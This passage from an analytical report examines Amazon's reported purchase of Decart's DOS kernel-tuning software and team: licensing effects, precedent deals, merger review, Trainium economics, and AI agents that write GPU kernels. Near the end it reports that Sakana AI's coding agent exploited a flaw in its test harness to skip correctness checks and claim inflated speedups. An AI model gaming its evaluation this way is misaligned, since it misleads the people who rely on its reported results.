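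Customers who license DOS for Nvidia or Google chips have the most at stake. Their existing contracts probably remain valid until they expire, whether Decart keeps them or transfers them to Amazon. But each new generation of GPU or TPU needs newly tuned kernels, and the engineers who write them will be working for Amazon, which sells a competing chip. The customers' software could fall behind within a year or two, even while their licenses are valid.

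Amazon has reason to continue this work for Nvidia GPUs, which AWS rents out alongside Trainium, because software that gets more out of them would help it serve more customers. It has much less reason to improve performance on Google's TPUs, which compete with Trainium and which AWS doesn't offer. DOS will most likely continue on Nvidia chips inside AWS and gradually disappear elsewhere. This prediction is based only on Amazon's interests, since the company has not announced whether it will renew DOS licenses, support other companies' chips, or sell the software outside its own cloud.

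### Adept, Covariant and Groq

Amazon had made two smaller, broadly similar deals in 2024. In June it hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, along with several co-founders and other employees, and licensed Adept's technology, models and some of its data. Adept was developing AI agents that could operate office software. In August Amazon hired the three co-founders of Covariant, which made AI models for warehouse robots, and about a quarter of its employees. It also took a non-exclusive license to Covariant's models, so Covariant could still license them to others.

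*Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that the financial terms of the Covariant deal were secret and called the earlier Adept deal a "not-quite acquisition". The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. Covariant and Adept both continued under new chief executives after Amazon hired their best-known people.

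The closest precedent in size is Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025, reported at $20 billion. Groq gave Nvidia a non-exclusive license and said it would remain independent and keep its cloud service running under a new chief executive. By February 12, 2026, less than two months after the deal, Groq's shareholders were getting $7.6 billion, or 38% of the reported price, according to The Information's *Groq Shareholders Get a $7.6 Billion Payout* (2026). Decart's investors might likewise get their money long before the founders have completed their five years.

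| | Adept | Covariant | Groq | Decart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2024 | August 2024 | December 2025 | November 2026 |
| Buyer or licensee | Amazon | Amazon | Nvidia | Amazon |
| Technology | Licensed | Licensed, non-exclusively | Licensed, non-exclusively | Sold |
| Published price | None | None | $20 billion, reported | About $7.5 billion, reported |
| The startup afterward | Continued under a new chief | Continued under a new chief | Continued under a new chief | Not announced |

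Adept, Covariant and Groq kept ownership of their technology. If Decart has sold DOS outright, it is giving up the product that probably earned most of its revenue and will have to rely on its models for income. Amazon announced that the deal needs clearance, whereas companies often complete license-and-hire arrangements without asking regulators first.

### Why regulators examine such deals

Competition authorities review mergers because a buyer may eliminate a competitor or gain control of something its competitors need. Many countries require companies to report large mergers and wait for approval. A young technology company may have little besides its code and engineers, so licensing the code and hiring the engineers can affect competition as much as buying the company. But reporting rules often cover purchases of shares or assets and leave out non-exclusive licenses and job offers. Regulators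 suspect that some buyers choose these deals to avoid a review.

Regulators have already looked into several such deals. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission had asked Amazon for details of the Adept deal. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with the AI startup Inflection, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff and licensed the technology, counted as a merger. It cleared the deal because it saw little threat to competition. The US Justice Department's reported investigation of Nvidia and Groq concerns the same issue.

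Amazon seems less exposed to that accusation here because it is openly buying assets and has said it needs clearance. Neither company has named the authorities that must clear the deal, but there are several candidates.

In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department share the work of reviewing mergers. American law requires companies to report many purchases of assets worth more than about $130 million, then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. If the reviewing agency asks for more information, the wait can last for months. The rules exempt some purchases of foreign assets that produce few sales in the United States. Decart does much of its work in Tel Aviv and has modest revenue, so the exemption may apply. Even then, the agencies could investigate the deal if they thought it would harm competition.

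Israel's Competition Authority could also review the deal, because Israeli law can treat the purchase of a company's main assets as a merger and both companies operate in the country. Whether they had to report the deal depends on their sales in Israel. If Decart ever accepted government research grants, it might need permission from the Israel Innovation Authority to transfer the resulting technology abroad. None of the coverage mentions such grants.

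Decart is probably too small to trigger an automatic review by the European Commission, but some EU countries can refer smaller deals to it. Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use AI chips more efficiently. The Commission examined whether Nvidia could use the purchase to make its GPUs work less well with competing software, and approved the deal without conditions in December 2024. The UK competition authority could also review the Decart deal if it found enough of a connection to the British market.

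The main objection to the purchase would be that Amazon could withdraw DOS from cloud providers and AI developers that use other chips. The harm would depend on how many of them rely on DOS and how easily they could replace it. Few probably rely on it, since Decart's reported revenue is several tens of millions of dollars at most. Nvidia and Google supply their own software for their chips, and large developers write their own kernels. Regulators may decide that the deal helps competition, because better software for Trainium would give customers an alternative to Nvidia, which sells far more AI chips than Amazon.

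A ban therefore seems unlikely. A regulator with moderate concerns could ask Amazon to honor existing DOS licenses and support them for some years. The strongest complaint would probably come from a cloud provider that depends on DOS, but Decart hasn't said which providers do. Google might also object, because its TPUs could lose support. Shahaf and Lior list Google among the companies that reportedly made offers for Decart, though none of the August reports named it as a bidder.

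As of early December 2026, neither company had announced that the deal had closed, and there was no public sign of a clearance, a formal investigation or an objection. This is weak evidence about the outcome, because American merger filings are confidential and less than two weeks had passed. If Amazon and Decart filed in the United States on the day of the announcement, a standard 30-day wait would end around December 23. Companies often take a few weeks to file, and if these two did, the wait would more likely end in January. Until the required waiting periods end, Amazon can't take control of DOS, and Decart has to keep making its own decisions about customers and prices.

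## Why Amazon wanted Decart's software and engineers

Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's AI models and custom chips, gave the company's reason for the purchase when he said that every advance in AI "starts with getting more out of every chip", i24NEWS reported. That reason fits what Amazon agreed to buy, but it doesn't explain why Amazon would pay a reported $7.5 billion for software it could already use as a Decart customer.

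### Amazon's chip business in late 2026

Amazon makes money from Trainium mainly by renting the chips to AWS customers. By mid-2026, revenue from Amazon's custom chips was running at more than $25 billion a year and more than doubling annually, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Joseph Chen, 2026). That figure covers all of Amazon's chips, including its general-purpose Graviton processors, so Trainium alone earns less.

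Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has also used a figure of $50 billion a year. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) explains that this is what the chip business would take in if it sold its chips outright, with AWS as one of the buyers. The figure is higher partly because a sale brings in the full price at once instead of as rent over several years. It is also hypothetical, since much of the $50 billion would be Amazon paying itself.

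The chips are part of a large expansion. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion, up 39% in a year, and an AWS operating profit of $17.8 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) puts Amazon's expected capital spending at $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Most of that is for AI data centers, and some is for robots and satellites. Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.3 million a year, though he didn't say how many were Trainium.

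Amazon is spending more cash than its business generates, with free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September. It still plans to spend significantly more in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *Cash flow "burned through"* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call.

Customers want more computing than AWS can supply. Jassy said they had already booked its capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). AWS had a $578 billion backlog of contracts signed but not yet fulfilled. Wallstreetcn reported that customers' commitments to spend on Trainium and Graviton had grown more than 20-fold in a year.

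Much of the demand for Trainium comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and in April Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS technology, including several generations of Trainium. Chen and Patel write that Anthropic already uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve Claude's users. It also uses them for the part of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the attempts are graded.

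These commitments make Trainium a serious business, but they are little evidence that an ordinary company would find the chip easy to use. Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much computing that they can afford specialists for every type of chip. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, which gave the two companies another reason to work together.

Amazon now wants to sell its Trainium chips outside its own cloud. TechSpot reports that it plans to ship them to customers' data centers from late 2027, at first as complete systems. Engineers led by Nafea Bshara and Ron Diamant are testing the chips in buildings that AWS didn't design and with other companies' networking equipment. Amazon prepared for this by moving Annapurna Labs out of AWS in December 2025. Annapurna now has its own profit and loss account and belongs to a division under DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy, according to Xie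 and colleagues.

Amazon's Trainium chips appeal to outside buyers because of their price. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip costs $20,000 to $25,000, while a comparable Nvidia GB200 costs about $53,000. But most buyers can't use the two equally well, because their software was written for Nvidia chips and their engineers are used to working with them.

### How Nvidia's software keeps customers on its chips

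Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, years before AI became its main market. Researchers who began training neural networks on GPUs wrote their code for CUDA, and later researchers built on that code. New techniques still usually appear first as code for Nvidia's chips, and developers who use other chips have to adapt it themselves or wait for someone else to do so.

Programmers are also more used to Nvidia's software. Students can learn CUDA on a gaming computer, and companies can rent Nvidia GPUs from almost any cloud provider. So many people have used CUDA that a programmer who hits an error can often find the answer online. A company that picks Trainium has fewer experienced people to hire and, until late 2027, only one place to rent the chip.

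A company deciding whether to switch has to compare a one-time cost with savings that build up over time. Let *C* be its yearly spending on chips, *s* the share it would save on the new chip, *n* the number of years it expects to benefit, and *K* the cost of moving its models. Switching pays if:

$$s\,C\,n > K$$

Suppose the new chip is 30% cheaper to use, the company expects to benefit for two years, and the move takes three engineers six months. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, *K* is $600,000, and only companies that spend more than $1 million a year on chips should switch. If better software cut the work to one month, *K* would be $100,000 and the threshold would fall to about $170,000. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a tool like DOS matters most to small and medium-sized customers, since the engineers' wages are trivial either way for a company that spends billions.

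The formula leaves out delay. Engineers who spend six months moving a model aren't improving it, and a startup may care more about its next release than about its computing bill.

Developers depend less on Nvidia for inference than for research. Chen and Patel point out that a finished model's design changes slowly, so a developer can tune it once and run it for months. Researchers try many designs and need all of them to work without special effort, which Trainium used to handle poorly. AWS has since hired the engineer who led Google's effort to run PyTorch directly on TPUs, and it uses up to 80,000 processor cores to test Trainium's software automatically. Chen and Patel prefer Trainium's profiler to Nvidia's and AMD's.

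Developers also sometimes abandon popular tools. On the October earnings call, Jassy recalled that people once expected Google's TensorFlow to be the dominant AI framework, and said that PyTorch is now much bigger (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He was arguing that no single AI model will win, and his example only partly applies to chips. Developers who moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch mostly kept using Nvidia's GPUs, because both frameworks run on CUDA. PyTorch still helps Amazon because programmers who use it don't have to deal with much of the chip's detail, which makes a tool like TorchNeuron possible.

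### Possible reasons for the purchase

Amazon says it wanted Decart so it could get more work from each chip. Amazon's shortage of capacity makes this a good reason, especially as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its Trainium chips, also has limited capacity.

But when a customer rents Trainium by the hour, faster software mainly helps the customer, who pays the same whether the chip is busy or idle. Amazon gains directly when it runs the model itself, as it does in Bedrock, an AWS service that offers many companies' models and typically charges by the token. If a chip produces 10% more tokens, Amazon has 10% more to sell. Amazon reported that the number of tokens Bedrock processes grew nearly 17-fold in a year, so this part of the business is becoming much more important.

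DOS also probably has little to add for Anthropic and OpenAI, unless Decart's engineers are better than theirs at writing low-level code for Trainium. Both companies write their own and will put great effort into "the last 5% of performance", Diamant said.

DOS can make it easier to switch to Trainium by moving models between chips, and Amazon needs more customers who are willing to switch. Amazon already has TorchNeuron for getting a model to run and the Neuron Kernel Interface for experts. A company that wants a fast model but has no kernel engineers needs something between the two, which is roughly what Decart says DOS provides.

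Peddie (2026) notes in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* that the plan to sell Trainium outside AWS makes this more pressing. Amazon currently helps some customers in person. Reactor, an AI infrastructure startup, began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. Amazon can't lend staff to every buyer, and helping customers is harder when the chips are in someone else's building.

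Making Trainium easier to use is a stronger reason for the deal in 2028 than in 2026. As long as customers book nearly everything AWS can install, it won't raise sales much, though it could change Amazon's mix of customers and reduce its reliance on Anthropic and OpenAI. If Jassy is right that most companies will soon use several AI models, they will have more models to tune for each chip.

DOS also made it easier to leave Trainium for another chip. As the owner, Amazon can decide which direction to support.

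Engineers like Decart's are scarce, and Amazon is hiring the company's whole research and engineering team. It has also reportedly tied the founders' money to five years of work. Amazon wouldn't need these terms if it wanted only the code.

Amazon knew Decart's engineers well. DeSantis called them a "technologically fearless team" from their earliest work together. Few engineers outside Decart have spent more than a year getting the most out of Trainium, and most of those probably work for Amazon, Anthropic or another large customer. Of the possible reasons for the deal, acquiring this expertise fits the terms best, though it also depends most on the skill staying rare.

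Buying Decart would keep its team from Amazon's rivals. Several other companies had shown interest in Decart in August, and a competitor that bought it could have ended DOS's support for Trainium. Even without buying Decart, Nvidia or Google could have hired the people who knew Trainium's strengths and weaknesses best.

The timing suggests that keeping Decart's team away from rivals was not Amazon's main reason, because no rival bid was public once Anthropic had withdrawn. Amazon also had little to fear from Anthropic's bid, since Anthropic would have used the team to run Claude partly on Trainium. The founders' reported promise not to start a competing business would keep them away from rivals, but buyers ask for such promises in ordinary acquisitions too. Amazon would be unlikely to mention this motive even if it had it, because regulators would object.

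According to Bloomberg's source, Amazon didn't buy Decart's video model, Lucy, or its world model, Oasis. Amazon could have used Lucy for shopping or its streaming services, and Oasis to train robots or self-driving cars, but it would presumably have bought the models if it had wanted them. The people who built them are joining Amazon and could build something similar there, but it would be strange to pay for those people and leave behind finished models that already have users.

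Amazon has also been working on other models. In early December it released Ergo, an open-weight language model with 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Xie and colleagues. DeSantis runs both the chip and model teams, and Decart's engineers may speed up Ergo and its successors, which would be another way to get more from the chips.

The first three reasons overlap, since the same engineers would make models run faster on Trainium and make them easier to move there. But their relative weight matters for the price, because savings on Amazon's own computing could begin within months, while sales to new customers depend on products that Amazon won't ship until late 2027.

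### How much Decart would have to save

The $7.5 billion price comes to $1.5 billion a year over five years, the period for which the founders have reportedly agreed to stay. If Decart's software and team reduced Amazon's computing costs by 5%, they would save that much on yearly costs of $30 billion. The 5% figure is an illustration, because Amazon hasn't published the saving it expects.

In general, if *P* is the price, *n* the number of years and *s* the share of costs saved, the yearly cost base needed to break even is:

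$$C = \frac{P}{n\,s}$$

The last column below adds a required 10% yearly return, calculated as if Amazon paid the whole price at the start. That raises the yearly benefit needed from $1.5 billion to about $2 billion. Amazon will reportedly pay in installments, so the benefit needed is probably between the figures in the two columns.

| Saving | Yearly computing cost needed to recover the price | Yearly computing cost needed for a 10% return |
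|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150 billion | $198 billion |
| 2% | $75 billion | $99 billion |
| 5% | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 10% | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% | $7.5 billion | $10 billion |

Amazon's $220 billion of capital spending pays for equipment that lasts for years, and much of it has nothing to do with running AI models. Comparing these figures with that total therefore doesn't show that a saving of less than 1% would be enough.

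If $150 billion of the $220 billion goes to AI computing and the equipment lasts five years on average, the 2026 purchases will cost $30 billion a year, not counting electricity or anything Amazon bought earlier. Amazon's total yearly cost of AI computing is therefore probably above the $30 billion in the example, and it will rise quickly if spending increases again in 2027.

Decart's software could reduce only part of that cost. If Amazon chooses the software for a quarter of $30 billion worth of computing, and customers control the rest, Decart would have to save 20% of $7.5 billion. If Amazon's AI costs double and it controls half of the computing, a 5% saving on $30 billion is enough again. Whether the purchase looks good depends mostly on the share of computing Amazon controls, which it doesn't publish.

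New sales could make up for smaller savings. AWS keeps about 39 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit, so at that rate it would need about $3.9 billion in extra sales to earn $1.5 billion. Those extra sales equal roughly 2% of AWS's current yearly sales, or about 16% of the custom-chip business's mid-2026 revenue rate (8% if that revenue doubles). They would have to be new sales, because a customer who switches from Nvidia GPUs to Trainium within AWS adds profit only to the extent that Amazon earns more on its own chips.

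Amazon can afford the deal. It spent $75.9 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, Wallstreetcn reported, so $7.5 billion is about nine days of spending at that rate. This may help explain why Amazon was willing to take the risk, but it might still have gotten more by spending the money on chips. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 each, $7.5 billion would buy 300,000 to 375,000 Trainium3 chips, if TSMC could make them.

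### Objections to the price

Decart has never published its revenue, and the highest outside estimates are in the tens of millions of dollars. Revenue matters less to a buyer that plans to use the software itself, but it still indicates how much customers think a product is worth. If DOS could save $1.5 billion a year at a cloud company with $30 billion in computing costs, that company should be willing to pay a tenth of the saving, or $150 million, which is well above any estimate of Decart's total revenue.

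Decart's revenue could be low even if its software works well. The company is young, each new customer may need weeks of its engineers' time, and a large cloud provider may hesitate to depend on a small startup that a competitor could buy. Some contracts may have been trials. Still, the low revenue is a reason to doubt that DOS was already producing savings of 5% or more across any large company's chips. If it wasn't, Amazon would be paying for results it expects after it owns Decart.

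DOS may be worth more to a cloud provider than it was to Anthropic, because most of a cloud provider's customers have no kernel engineers. That would make Anthropic's withdrawal less troubling. But the same argument limits the possible savings. If Anthropic and OpenAI use most of the Trainium chips and don't need DOS, Amazon is paying for improvements on only the remaining chips.

The published speedups come mostly from Lucy and may not carry over to language models, which account for most of the demand for AI computing. Amazon could have tested DOS on its own language models before signing, but neither company has said whether it did. DeSantis said the expected benefits included training and reinforcement learning as well as inference.

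Amazon also risks depending on a small number of people. It will own the code even if Decart's engineers leave, but it needs engineers to retune the code for each new chip, and it expects to release Trainium4 in the coming months. The founders have agreed to stay, but nobody has reported comparable terms for the rest of the team, some of whom will become rich enough to leave. Amazon can reduce the risk by having Decart's engineers train others and write their methods into its standard tools, although success would weaken the case for having bought this particular team.

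The hardest objection to answer is that Amazon could have licensed DOS or built its own version. Even if a license had cost $100 million a year, more than Decart's reported revenue, $7.5 billion would have paid for 75 years. Amazon also had many of the people needed to build a rival product, because its Annapurna unit wrote the Neuron Kernel Interface, TorchNeuron and the profiler that Decart's engineers relied on.

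A license wouldn't have let Amazon decide what the engineers worked on, so Decart could have assigned its best people to Google's chips or the next version of Oasis. The license might also have ended, or become less useful, if a competitor bought Decart, which was plainly for sale by the autumn. Amazon could have written protections into a long contract, including access to the code, but the contract couldn't have kept the engineers from leaving.

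Building the software would have taken Amazon time. Bshara said in a Globes article by Gilead on December 1 that Amazon's engineers had reached a "dead end". Bshara added that the team then used AI coding agents to create two tools that significantly improved the chip's performance. So Amazon made at least some progress on its own, using the technology most likely to make Decart's skills less valuable.

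### AI agents that write kernels

Writing kernels suits AI agents unusually well, because a computer can check the results. An agent writes a kernel, runs it, checks the output against a slower version known to be correct, and measures how long it took. It then uses the measurements to try again, and can repeat this thousands of times without a person involved.

Early results were modest. In *KernelBench* (2025), Ouyang, Guo and colleagues gave language models 250 PyTorch programs and asked them to write faster GPU kernels that produced the same output. The best models wrote a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's in fewer than 20% of cases.

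By the end of 2025, researchers had an agent system that worked on Amazon's own chip. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, a group that included AWS researchers, described it in *AccelOpt* (2025). The system divides the work among three language-model agents:

1. A planner studies measurements from the current kernel and suggests changes.
2. An executor writes the new code, which the system tests for correctness and speed. The best versions go forward to the next round.
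3. A summarizer compares slow and fast versions of a kernel and records the lesson in a shared memory, which the planner consults later.

The memory replaces the advice that a human expert on the chip would normally give. This matters for Trainium because language models have been trained on far less code for it than for Nvidia's GPUs.

The researchers tested AccelOpt on kernels taken from real language models. It raised the kernels' average speed from 49% to 61% of the hardware's maximum on the first Trainium chip, and from 45% to 59% on Trainium2. Judging by these averages, the kernels ran about 25% to 30% faster. Using free, open models, AccelOpt matched the improvements from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at one twenty-sixth of the cost.

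Anyone with access to the chip could get that gain cheaply, but the system still left about 40% of the possible speed unused. It improved individual kernels, whereas much of Decart's work on Lucy dealt with how to lay out a whole model within each chip and across several.

Other systems have achieved broader coverage. *KernelEvolve* (Liao et al., 2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs and for Meta's own chip. It produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench problems and cut development time from weeks to hours. Like Amazon, Meta had its own chip that few outsiders could program, and it used agents to address that problem. *CUDA Agent* (Dai et al., 2026) describes a model trained specifically to write GPU kernels. It beat PyTorch's own compiler on about nine in ten of KernelBench's hardest problems and on nearly all of the easier ones.

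The success rate on KernelBench rose from under a fifth to nearly 100% in about a year. However, KernelBench compares kernels with PyTorch, not with kernels that experts have spent weeks tuning. Once agents could pass it so easily, it became a poor guide to whether they could replace Decart's engineers.

A faster kernel also speeds up only its own part of a model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's coding agent made an important kernel 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. To save 5% across all its computing, Amazon would need improvements of that size in kernels that together account for more than a quarter of the running time. An agent can make many such improvements, but someone has to find out which parts of the computation take the most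 time.

Agents can also cheat. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made kernels 10 to 100 times faster. The company soon acknowledged that the agent had used a flaw in the testing program to avoid the correctness check. An engineer who knows the chip would recognize many of these results as impossible because they exceed the limits set by the chip's speed and memory.

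In 2026, practice has advanced as quickly as the research. AI agents helped Amazon develop both TorchNeuron and its tool for expert programmers, according to TechSpot's summary of a Bloomberg feature. Chen and Patel credit agents for the rapid progress of Trainium's software. Bryce Schmidtchen, a co-founder of Reactor, was surprised by "how quickly it's improving" and said the company now had a "playbook" for moving models. Reactor's experience shows that agents have made switching chips easier, but not yet enough to change its preference for Nvidia's chips, on which it still does most of its work.

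One can reasonably argue that AI agents will make Decart's skill less valuable. If a startup with a few Amazon employees and a group of agents can move a model in two months in the spring of 2026, better agents may need only days in 2028. Customers could then do for themselves what DOS does, and they wouldn't need Amazon to own it. Nvidia would also lose some of its hold on developers, and Amazon would get that benefit without paying for Decart.

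Agents could instead make an expert team worth more. Suppose an engineer who once tuned two models a year can now supervise agents that tune 20. That engineer produces ten times as much value if Amazon has 20 models worth tuning, and it has far more, counting its own models, those it offers through Bedrock and those of its customers. The engineer would decide how to divide a model among the chips, design tests that agents can't cheat, and find the mistakes they keep making. Decart's engineers could also tell Annapurna what to change in the next chip to fix problems that kernel tuning can't.

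For now, AI agents still leave a lot for experts to do, and Amazon's behavior is consistent with that. It had been using agents on Trainium's software for months when it signed the agreement, and it still wanted Decart's team. But Amazon's competitors and customers have agents too, so the advantage of having Decart's engineers will probably shrink over time, even if the engineers themselves become more productive.

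The sooner that happens, the more Amazon must gain each year to justify the price. If the team's large lead over what others can do with agents lasts five years, Amazon needs a benefit of $1.5 billion a year. If it lasts only two years, Amazon needs $3.75 billion a year, equal to a 5% saving on $75 billion of computing. Given how far agents have come since early 2025, five years seems optimistic for tuning individual kernels but more plausible for designing whole systems and future chips. Amazon will have to move Decart's engineers toward that design work quickly to get its money's worth.
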